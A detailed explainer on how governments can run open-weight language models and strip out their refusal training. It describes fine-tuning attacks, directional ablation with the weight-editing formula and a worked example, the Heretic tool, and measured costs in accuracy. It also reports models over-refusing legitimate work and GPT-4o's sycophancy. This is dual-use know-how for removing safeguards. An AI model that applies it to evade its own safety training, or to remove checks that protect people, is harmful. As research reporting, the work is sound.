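# How Governments Can Replace Restricted AI Models with Open-Weight Models Stripped of Refusals

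## What a vendor controls, and what it loses when weights are downloadable

A company that supplies an AI model to a government can forbid certain uses by contract, train the model to decline certain requests, watch for abuse, and cut off customers who break the rules. A government that dislikes these conditions can instead download a model whose weights are public, remove the training that makes it decline requests, and run it on its own machines. The best downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by a matter of months, so a vendor's refusal may do little to limit what a government can do with AI.

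### Closed and open-weight models

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mainly of its weights, which are billions or even trillions of numbers. A computer adjusts them during training, and afterwards they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Running the model means loading the weights onto suitable chips and doing a great deal of arithmetic. This doesn't require a connection to the developer, so whoever holds the weights largely controls the model.

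Only the developer and its licensed hosts hold copies of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. Users send requests to the developer's or host's servers and receive answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program call another. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's models, the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.AI, or OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call such models "open source", but the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two terms because an open-source release also covers components such as code and training data, on terms that leave users free to study, modify and share the model. A government that wants to run a model its own way mainly needs the weights.

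Some arrangements fall between closed and open release, such as access for vetted testers only. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places them on a spectrum and puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. Until then, a developer can still update its safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down. Afterward, it can do none of these things to copies that others hold, and it cannot undo the release.

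Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and the same technique can teach a model to stop declining requests.

### The vendor's controls

Anthropic sued the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, for labelling the company a supply chain risk, and the case put an unusually detailed account of the company's controls on the public record. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three layers of protection around the commercial version of Claude. Training shapes how the model behaves. Real-time safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. A usage policy lists applications that customers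 agree to avoid. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only some of these protections.

By January 2026, the usage policy for the department's platform partners was looser than the commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The court called it a "purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. Such a clause can restrain a customer that respects its contracts, or one that fears discovery and wants to keep the supplier. Developers of open-weight models can write similar prohibitions into a licence, but they often do not know who has a copy of the model.

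After the main training run, the developer trains the model further to decline certain requests. This refusal training changes the weights themselves, so it remains in downloaded copies. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are released, and warn that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. The framework is a joint document from Z.AI, a leading open-weight developer, and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

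Filters are programs separate from the weights, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. A developer can ship them alongside an open-weight model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off. Even a closed vendor may give them up for a government customer. The safeguard on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

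A vendor has to notice abuse before it can cut anyone off, so vendors check who their customers are (as banks do under "know your customer" rules), look for suspicious patterns in usage, and close accounts. In a statement on its dispute with the department, Anthropic said it had cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue, and had shut down party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude. A vendor can't do any of this with a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues list partial substitutes, such as tracking modified versions that people host publicly, or embedding a hidden fingerprint in the weights so that investigators can trace a derivative to its source. These might help with a model that circulates on the internet, but they would reveal very little about one on an isolated military network.

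The last two controls are updates and withdrawal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, but went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b in the same way, since it is an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A developer can stop offering the file, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* considers useful because it slows the spread, but existing copies keep working. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it, and a government that prefers the old behaviour has no reason to.

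### What survives the download

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. A company that rents out an open-weight model from its own servers can still filter use and ban users. A government would therefore meet many of the usual controls if it used such a service, but not if it ran its own copy.

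The institute lists refusal training among the techniques that remain, but says it is often easy to reverse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart), but the institute's testers got past these refusals by trying a few more times, without having to reverse the training.

The table compares three settings. The middle column is based on the District Court's findings on Claude Gov, which show that a closed vendor can lose much of its control without publishing any weights.

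| Control | Closed model on the vendor's own servers | Claude Gov on US national security systems | Open-weight copy run offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | In force, and the vendor can look for breaches | In force, but the vendor cannot see breaches | A licence at most, with no view of breaches |
| Refusal training | Present | Present | Present until the user removes it |
| Filters | Can block requests | Score prompts but cannot block | None, unless the user adds them |
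| Monitoring | Vendor can see usage | Vendor cannot see prompts | None by the developer |
| Account bans | Available | No means of shutting off the deployed model | None |
| Updates | Vendor decides | Vendor supplies a new model, which the government tests first | User decides |
| Withdrawal | Available | Only by withholding future models | Only by halting further downloads |

The parties disputed the middle column in court. The department argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The District Court found that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had it, and that Claude models do not receive updates as ordinary software does, so the vendor has to train a new model to replace the old one. A federal appeals court hearing a parallel case in Washington treated that replacement as more important. According to Bot Mutiny's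 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion, the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude when it trains each new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Both courts can be right, because the vendor can't control the copy already running but has considerable influence over the next one. A state that relies on open-weight models is in a similar but milder position. It can keep its present copy for as long as it likes, which the UK AI Security Institute counts among the benefits of open weights, since no provider can change or retire the model. But it will get better models only if developers keep publishing them.

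A developer can also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, a form of control that lasts after the weights are released. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that such filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. However, Casper and colleagues cite an attempt on gpt-oss that did not work, and Tse and colleagues note that a user can give a filtered model the missing information in a document or through a search tool.

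Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing the uses that governments and vendors have argued about most. In the evidence that Casper and colleagues review, it gives lasting protection when developers filter out entire fields of science or engineering, but not when they target niche scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. Mass surveillance depends on reading, summarising and cross-referencing many records, and a developer that removed those abilities would hardly have a product worth releasing.

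### Two kinds of refusal

In public argument, "refusal" can mean either a company declining a contract or disallowing a use, or a model declining a request. The District Court's order contains a clear example of each.

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts because Anthropic had trained it for the general public. Anthropic had not intended to block the CDC's legitimate work, and when it learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to fix it.

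In the second case, by contrast, Anthropic agreed in negotiations with the Department of War to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company's leadership made this decision, and it would have stood whether or not Claude would answer a given prompt.

A model's refusal is a tendency in its weights that varies from one attempt to the next, which is why repeated attempts worked for the British testers. The model also has little information beyond the text it receives and cannot check whether the person asking works at a public health laboratory, so it will sometimes refuse legitimate users and help people it should have refused. Clever prompting can get around a refusal, and someone who has the weights can remove the tendency through training.

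A company's decision has legal and commercial weak points, though no prompt or fine-tuning run will change it. A customer may break the terms where the vendor cannot see. A government may try to compel supply. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets Washington direct private industry for national defence. The customer may also go elsewhere, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from.

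People arguing about a vendor's contract terms often cite evidence about its model's behaviour, or the reverse. The dispute between Anthropic and the department was over contract terms, but at the appeal hearing in May 2026 Judge Gregory Katsas raised the model's behaviour. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reasonable worry about any large language model, so it gives little reason to prefer one supplier to another. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, meaning models whose inner workings nobody can readily inspect. Changing vendors would free the department from Anthropic's contract terms, but the replacement model would also be unpredictable.

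A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines no longer needs a company's permission for a particular use, though the licence still applies. Downloading the model doesn't remove any refusals the developer trained into its weights. Removing them is a separate technical job.

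## How refusals are removed from an open-weight model

A government that wants an open-weight model to stop refusing its requests can choose one that seldom refuses, train the refusals away, or edit the weights directly. It can also combine these methods, since a model that seldom refuses has fewer refusals to remove. Researchers usually measure success by the share of harmful test requests the model complies with. A government's own requests may be milder or more unusual, so these percentages only roughly predict its results.

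### Choosing a model that refuses little

Unmodified open-weight models differ greatly in how often they refuse. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of questions that US Army veterans wrote to resemble soldiers' everyday queries, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered only 3.0%. A government that picked the DeepSeek model would get answers to most such questions without modifying it.

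In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined a newer and stronger model, GLM-5.2. It was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it that June. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, much as a foreign government would. The testers gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals.

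The testers also had the model work as an agent, taking one action after another with software tools, but this time it refused none of the 10 tasks that required it to develop an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber offence "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". A military hacking unit has no reason to describe its work as a crime, so it would rarely meet the refusals seen in the first test.

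GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models in the test, though fewer than other Chinese models. The gap with the US models doesn't come from refusal training alone, because they ran with the filters that ordinary customers face, while GLM-5.2 ran from its downloaded weights.

The UK AI Security Institute likewise describes its cyber tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

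Refusals also vary with the topic and the reason a user gives. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), published by the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, reports on a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs. The testers put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. They tried each request once and never followed up, so a persistent user would probably get further.

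Choosing a permissive model takes no extra work, but it limits a government's choice of models. The refusals that remain tend to concern the subjects that developers worried about most. A government that wants answers on those subjects, or prefers a stricter model for other reasons, has to change the weights.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removes refusals by training the model on examples in which a harmful request receives a helpful answer. The model learns to comply in general, including with requests that were not among the examples.

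Fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can remove many of a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models whose developers had invested heavily in refusal training. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions drawn from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had another AI model rate the answers. Ten examples raised the share of answers with the worst rating from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 100 examples, the share for Llama-2-7b-Chat rose to 80.0%.

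GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, so the researchers trained it through a paid OpenAI service for less than $0.20. Refusal training was therefore fragile in closed models too, though OpenAI could still screen the training data.

The same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported similar results for the largest Llama 2 model. That model has 70 billion parameters (roughly, another word for weights) and was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. The researchers fine-tuned it for less than $200 on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%, and the fine-tuned version refused five. On a second test set, the fine-tuned version refused five of 520, or about 1%.

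Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) kept the cost down by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. A layer of the model normally multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights W. The adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, and training changes only the thin matrices A and B. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would contain 64 million numbers. An A with 10 rows and a B with 10 columns would contain 160,000 between them.

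*Badllama 3*, a 2024 paper on the next generation of Meta's models, estimates that removing refusals took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. It reports that this took 30 minutes on one GPU for a 70-billion-parameter model. The result can be a file of under 100 megabytes that other people attach to their own copies of the model, so only one person has to do the training. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), the research organisation FAR.AI reported that fine-tuning had also stripped the safeguards from DeepSeek R1 while preserving the quality of its responses.

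### Why a little training is enough

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat harmful instructions, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

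After such an opening, a model tends to go on to refuse, even without special training. The researchers showed this with the base version of Llama 2, which had been through the main training run but no refusal training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they forced each answer to start with a stock phrase of refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

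Further into a harmful answer, the trained model and the base model behaved much alike, because refusal training had done little to change how the model continues an answer it has already begun. Fine-tuning therefore only has to change the opening. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

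Refusals can even weaken by accident. In their 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on a widely used collection of harmless instructions, and the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 versions of eight newer models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. Training on general instructions usually weakened refusals, while training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. A defence ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own staff work might weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

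Cao and colleagues also tested whether these models had lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model they built a probe, a simple statistical test that reads the model's internal state, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Slightly later, just before the answer begins, the gap between the two groups had shrunk, to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals.

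These models still contained the information that a request is harmful, although a probe can't show whether a model uses it. The change was in the internal state from which the model produces its first token, which fits the 2024 finding that fine-tuning mainly affects how an answer begins.

### Directional ablation

Directional ablation, or abliteration, removes refusals without training. As a model processes text, its layers produce a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to particular directions in that space.

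Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to refusing. They ran the model on harmful requests, which it would normally refuse, and on harmless ones, which it would normally accept. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, which gave a vector pointing from accepting towards refusing. They then scaled this vector to a length of 1 to get the refusal direction, written r̂.

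They then tested whether this direction, r̂, controls the behaviour of 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the part of the activations that lay along r̂, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. When they added r̂ to the activations for harmless requests, the models began refusing those. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

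To make the removal permanent, they edited the weights:

W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

W is any weight matrix that adds its output to the activations passed between layers, and r̂ᵀ is r̂ written as a row instead of a column. The term r̂r̂ᵀW is the part of W that produces output along the refusal direction. Subtracting it from W leaves a matrix that cannot produce output along that direction.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the average activation is (4, 5) on refused requests and (1, 1) on accepted ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose that W turns some input into the activation (3, 1). The component of this activation along r̂ is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Multiplying r̂ by 2.6 gives (1.56, 2.08), and subtracting that from (3, 1) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is what the edited matrix W' produces from the same input. Its component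 along r̂ is 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, so none of the refusal signal is left.

An activation of (4, −3) has no component along r̂, so the edit doesn't change it. A real model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and the edit removes only one, which helps explain why most of the model's other abilities survive, though usually with some loss.

Fine-tuning requires examples of harmful answers, whereas this method needs only the requests. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. Without the developer's default instructions, the six edited models they tested complied with 61% to 80% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests. With those instructions, the three Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23%, while the three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still complied with 78% or more. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides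 what instructions it receives, so a government could leave the defaults out.

### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction they found might represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal itself, and they described their paper as an existence proof. Later researchers found a more complicated structure.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for families of directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, they found a cone of up to five dimensions, meaning that as many as five separate directions can be mixed in varying proportions and the result still controls refusal. A single direction can therefore be enough to switch refusals off, but other directions would also work.

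Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some categories concerned safety, such as requests for help with crime, and others concerned questions that were incomplete, ambiguous or asked for something the model cannot do. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles, so the directions were related but clearly distinct.

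Adding any of these directions to the activations nevertheless made the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how they worded the refusal. Removing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues deleted the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals in every category.

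A government would probably prefer the narrower edit, because the refusals it leaves in place are mostly responses to questions that lack essential details. An intelligence analyst gains nothing from a model that guesses in those cases.

### How far removal scales

The best open-weight models are now much larger than those tested in 2023 and 2024, and Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold at greater scale. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin of the security company Cracken AI tried directional ablation on 24 models, the largest being Moonshot's Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters. The company wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking tests. The 2024 paper had suggested that editing two or three layers could be enough, but in many newer models, especially the largest, the refusal signal extended across many layers,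 so the researchers had to edit more of them.

They aimed to remove only refusals about cybersecurity. On their own test set, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. It still refused all requests for explicit content, 88% of those for misinformation and 44% of those that would violate someone's privacy. But on requests from public benchmarks, cybercrime refusals fell only from 88% to 51%.

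The gap between 7% and 51% matters to anyone who hopes to use such a model widely. Hadetskyi and colleagues observed that an edited model complies less readily as requests become less similar to those used to find the refusal direction. Both figures may also make the method look more effective than it is, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases and could have missed evasive answers. A government could narrow the gap by finding the direction with a broader range of requests from its own work, but it would first have to learn where the model still refuses.

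The developer's method of safety training was the best predictor of whether a model kept its refusals, while the model's size did not predict this. With the same procedure, refusals fell by as much as 39 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 in the larger Qwen3-14B. They did not change at all in Mistral-Large, a 123-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that other techniques can still strip Mistral-Large of its refusals, but those techniques remove them on every subject.

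Many governments would accept a model stripped of all its refusals. A security company may want to keep refusals about violence or privacy, but a military or an intelligence service has little use for them, so its task is easier than the selective removal Cracken AI attempted. According to Hadetskyi and colleagues, publicly available stripped versions of Kimi K2 already refuse only 0% to 20% of requests across all domains. Removal therefore works at trillion-parameter scale, and indiscriminate removal eliminates refusals more thoroughly than selective removal does.

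Tech Against Terrorism's pilot included two models stripped of refusals, which third parties had built from open-weight models and shared publicly. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. Across all 27 models in the pilot, 57% of answers were full refusals. Hadley calls the two systems community builds but doesn't give their size, so they are weak evidence about the largest models. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed.

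Kimi K3 is harder to judge. In July 2026, Hadley wrote that nobody outside Moonshot could say how much of the model's safeguards would survive an attempt to remove them once its weights were public. He added that no major laboratory that publishes weights had answered the same question about its own models. For cyber operations, whether the safeguards survive may matter little, because Kimi K3 attempted such operations in the joint British and American tests with its refusal training intact.

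## What removing refusals costs in performance

Editing a model to stop it refusing usually makes it somewhat worse at other tasks. The most detailed figures for military use come from FitzGerald and colleagues, who reported in February 2026 how often 34 models refused soldiers' questions and how much accuracy one of those models lost when the researchers removed its refusals.

The researchers all work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells AI for military use. The company would benefit if armed forces concluded that general-purpose models refuse too much and that removing the refusals afterwards damages them too much. Tyler Saltsman, its founder and a co-author of the study, told Defense One (2026) that AI agents from the well-known commercial developers pose a particular risk to the military. The company keeps its tests of military knowledge private, although US service members and civil servants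 can ask to audit them.

### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

The main test consists of 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. The principal author had spent 20 years in the special forces. The veterans aimed for realistic questions that soldiers ask often, but also chose ones that a model was likely to refuse.

Because 221 questions is a small set, the researchers used AI to make two larger ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote 1,047 questions on 62 subjects, such as coordinating drone swarms. Many of these are unrealistic, and some have no answer, such as one about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment that doesn't specify the carrier. For the other set, three models wrote variations on the veterans' questions, and the researchers kept the 1,500 that the same models rated highest. Models that answered more of the veterans' questions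 also answered more of the variations, with a correlation above 0.9. But the variations were milder, and gpt-oss-20b answered 20.7% of them, compared with 3.0% of the originals.

To score each response, a program first searched it for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another AI model judged whether the response was a refusal, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject), or an admission that the model lacked the information. Blank responses went into a separate category, since they probably came from filters around the model. Everything else counted as an answer. The researchers had first tried using the judge alone, but its safety training sometimes led it to mark full answers as refusals. The answer rate includes confident mistakes as well as correct answers.

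DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of the veterans' set, the highest rate among the 31 general-purpose models, while gpt-oss-20b's 3.0% was among the lowest. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39.2% and GPT 5.2 answered 4.2%. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% with its reasoning mode off and 16.6% with it on.

EdgeRunner 20B, which the company EdgeRunner had already fine-tuned from gpt-oss-20b for military work, also answered only 3.0%, so military fine-tuning does not remove refusals by itself. Another of the company's models, EdgeRunner Medium, answered 63.7%, but it was built on a different open-weight model, Mistral Small 3.2. The researchers did not test Mistral Small 3.2 before fine-tuning, so the higher rate may reflect a more permissive starting point.

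### How much ordinary work refusals block

gpt-oss-20b refused 97% of questions chosen to provoke refusals, but it may still be useful to a soldier. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of them. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%, compared with 25.8% of the veterans' questions. However, the researchers had reviewed the questions to keep out violence, and asking a model to choose between answers is a tamer request than asking it how to do something. Refusal rates for everyday military work probably fall between those in the two tests.

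In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 real requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The requests were not chosen because models were likely to refuse them. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused none of the requests for help reading system logs, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. Llama 3.3 70B, the only open-weight model of the three, refused the least, at 6.6%.

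The models refused students who said they were authorised to do the work more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). When the researchers removed the claim of authorisation from the refused requests, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which runs language models on its own machines to translate and summarise documents, was the setting for a more recent test. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 of the most disturbing passages in the court's public criminal rulings. One of the researchers works at the court. Gemma 4 31B, which Google released in 2026, almost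 never refused, but it attached warnings to 26.5% of its translations. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B neither refused nor added warnings. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.8% of the requests.

The Swiss researchers also tried a one-sentence instruction that identified Llama as an assistant at the court, which halved its refusals on a sample of 500 requests. This does not reduce accuracy, so it makes sense to try it before editing any weights, even though claims of authorisation backfired in the cyber competition.

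### What ablation cost a military model

FitzGerald and colleagues then applied directional ablation to EdgeRunner 20B. They used Heretic, a free program that automatically searches for good settings, and ran it for 10,000 trials. They tested versions edited to different degrees on ten sets of military questions and seven general benchmarks. The losses in the table are relative, so a 2% loss lowers a score of 80 to 78.4.

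| Veterans' questions answered | Average loss on military tasks | Average loss on general tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (before ablation) | – | – |
| 69.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 88.2% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| 93.1% | 14.3% | 5.6% |
| 84.5% | 28.2% | 7.8% |
| 82.7% | 34.2% | 10.3% |

No setting raised the model's answer rate above 93.1% on the questions the veterans wrote. Heavier editing beyond that point reduced both its accuracy and its answer rate. The researchers write that answer rates in the high 90s require performance losses of 10% to 30%, but the model reached such rates only on the synthetic questions.

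The losses varied widely by subject. At the setting that answered 93.1% of the veterans' questions, the model lost 24.0% of its score on questions about the C-130, a military transport aircraft, but only 4.0% on cyber questions. Its scores on school mathematics did not change significantly at any setting. The researchers read cases where the original model had been right and a heavily edited version was wrong, and found no clear pattern. The edited model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often, so a user would have little warning of its errors.

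Whether an edit is worth making depends on how often the original model refuses. Suppose a unit sends the model 1,000 requests, and it refuses 100 and answers the other 900 correctly. The edit that raised the answer rate from 3.0% to 69.5% produced answers to about 69% of the questions that had gone unanswered. At that rate, the unit would get 969 answers, and a 2% loss of accuracy would leave 949 correct, 49 more than before. The edit that reached 93.1% would produce 993 answers, but a 14.3% loss would leave only 851 correct, fewer than the original model's 900.

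If accuracy falls equally on all requests, the lighter edit outperforms the original model once the original refuses more than about 3% of them, and the heavier edit does so above about 15%. At the 12.2% refusal rate of the cyber competition, only the lighter edit would help. This calculation overstates the benefit of editing because it treats a wrong answer as no worse than a refusal, when a soldier who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

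FitzGerald and colleagues also tested a publicly available version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that someone else had edited with Heretic. The edit raised the model's answer rate on the veterans' set from 41.8% to 95.5%, a higher rate than any version of EdgeRunner 20B reached. It also lowered the model's average score on the general benchmarks by 12.3% and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult questions, by 27.8%.

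Heretic's measurements showed little sign of this damage. The program checks for side effects by giving the original and edited models harmless prompts and comparing the probabilities they assign to the first token of the answer. It measures the difference as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and was only 0.10 for the edited Gemma model. A model can begin its answer almost exactly as before and still go wrong later in a long chain of reasoning, so a government needs to test an edited model on complete tasks.

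### Smaller losses in later tests

Newer models have lost much less in some tests. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) made 42 edited versions of ten models, several of them released in 2026, and tested them on knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. The models had roughly 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9.

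Many of these models still refused often, which partly explains why their losses were small. The unedited models refused 80.2% of 972 harmful prompts, and the edited ones refused 31.5% on average. But one edited version of Gemma 4 31B refused only 0.6%, down from 89.3%. It was among the 42, so it lost at most 4.2 points on average. A model can therefore stop refusing almost entirely without losing as much performance as FitzGerald and colleagues reported for Gemma 3 12B.

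Young also tested eight stripped models that other people had published. Four of them refused less than his own best version of the same model, and their average scores stayed within one point of the originals. One of the four, a stripped version of the Qwen3.8-27B model that Alibaba released in August 2026, refused 1.4% of the harmful prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version. A government might do better to download such a model than to make its own with standard settings, if it trusts the source.

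Edits that do more damage to a model do not reliably make it more compliant. One of Young's stronger edits to Gemma 4 31B lowered its test scores by an average of 21.4 points, including 53.0 points on a programming test, and the model still refused about a fifth of the harmful prompts. Across 56 edited models, Young found no correlation between the change in test scores and the KL divergence, a measure that editing programs rely on. When he repeated ten of the edits with a different random starting point, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2.

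These results weaken EdgeRunner's case but do not refute it, because Young used general benchmarks and switched off the models' reasoning modes. In EdgeRunner's tests, heavier edits reduced performance more on military subjects than on general ones, by 14.3% against 5.6% at the setting with the highest answer rate. An army that looked only at public benchmarks could therefore underestimate the loss in military performance. Edited models may also answer a prompt without giving useful help. In Young's four main model families, a second AI judge rated only 75.1% of the edited models' unrefused answers as harmful, meaning they gave what the prompt asked for.

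The Swiss test is closer to a government's actual work. Wuhrmann and colleagues ran Heretic on Llama 3.3 70B but replaced the program's standard evaluation prompts with 50 court requests that the model had refused. Refusals on the court test fell from 6.8% to zero. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 0.7 points, and three AI judges rated its translations less than 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale.

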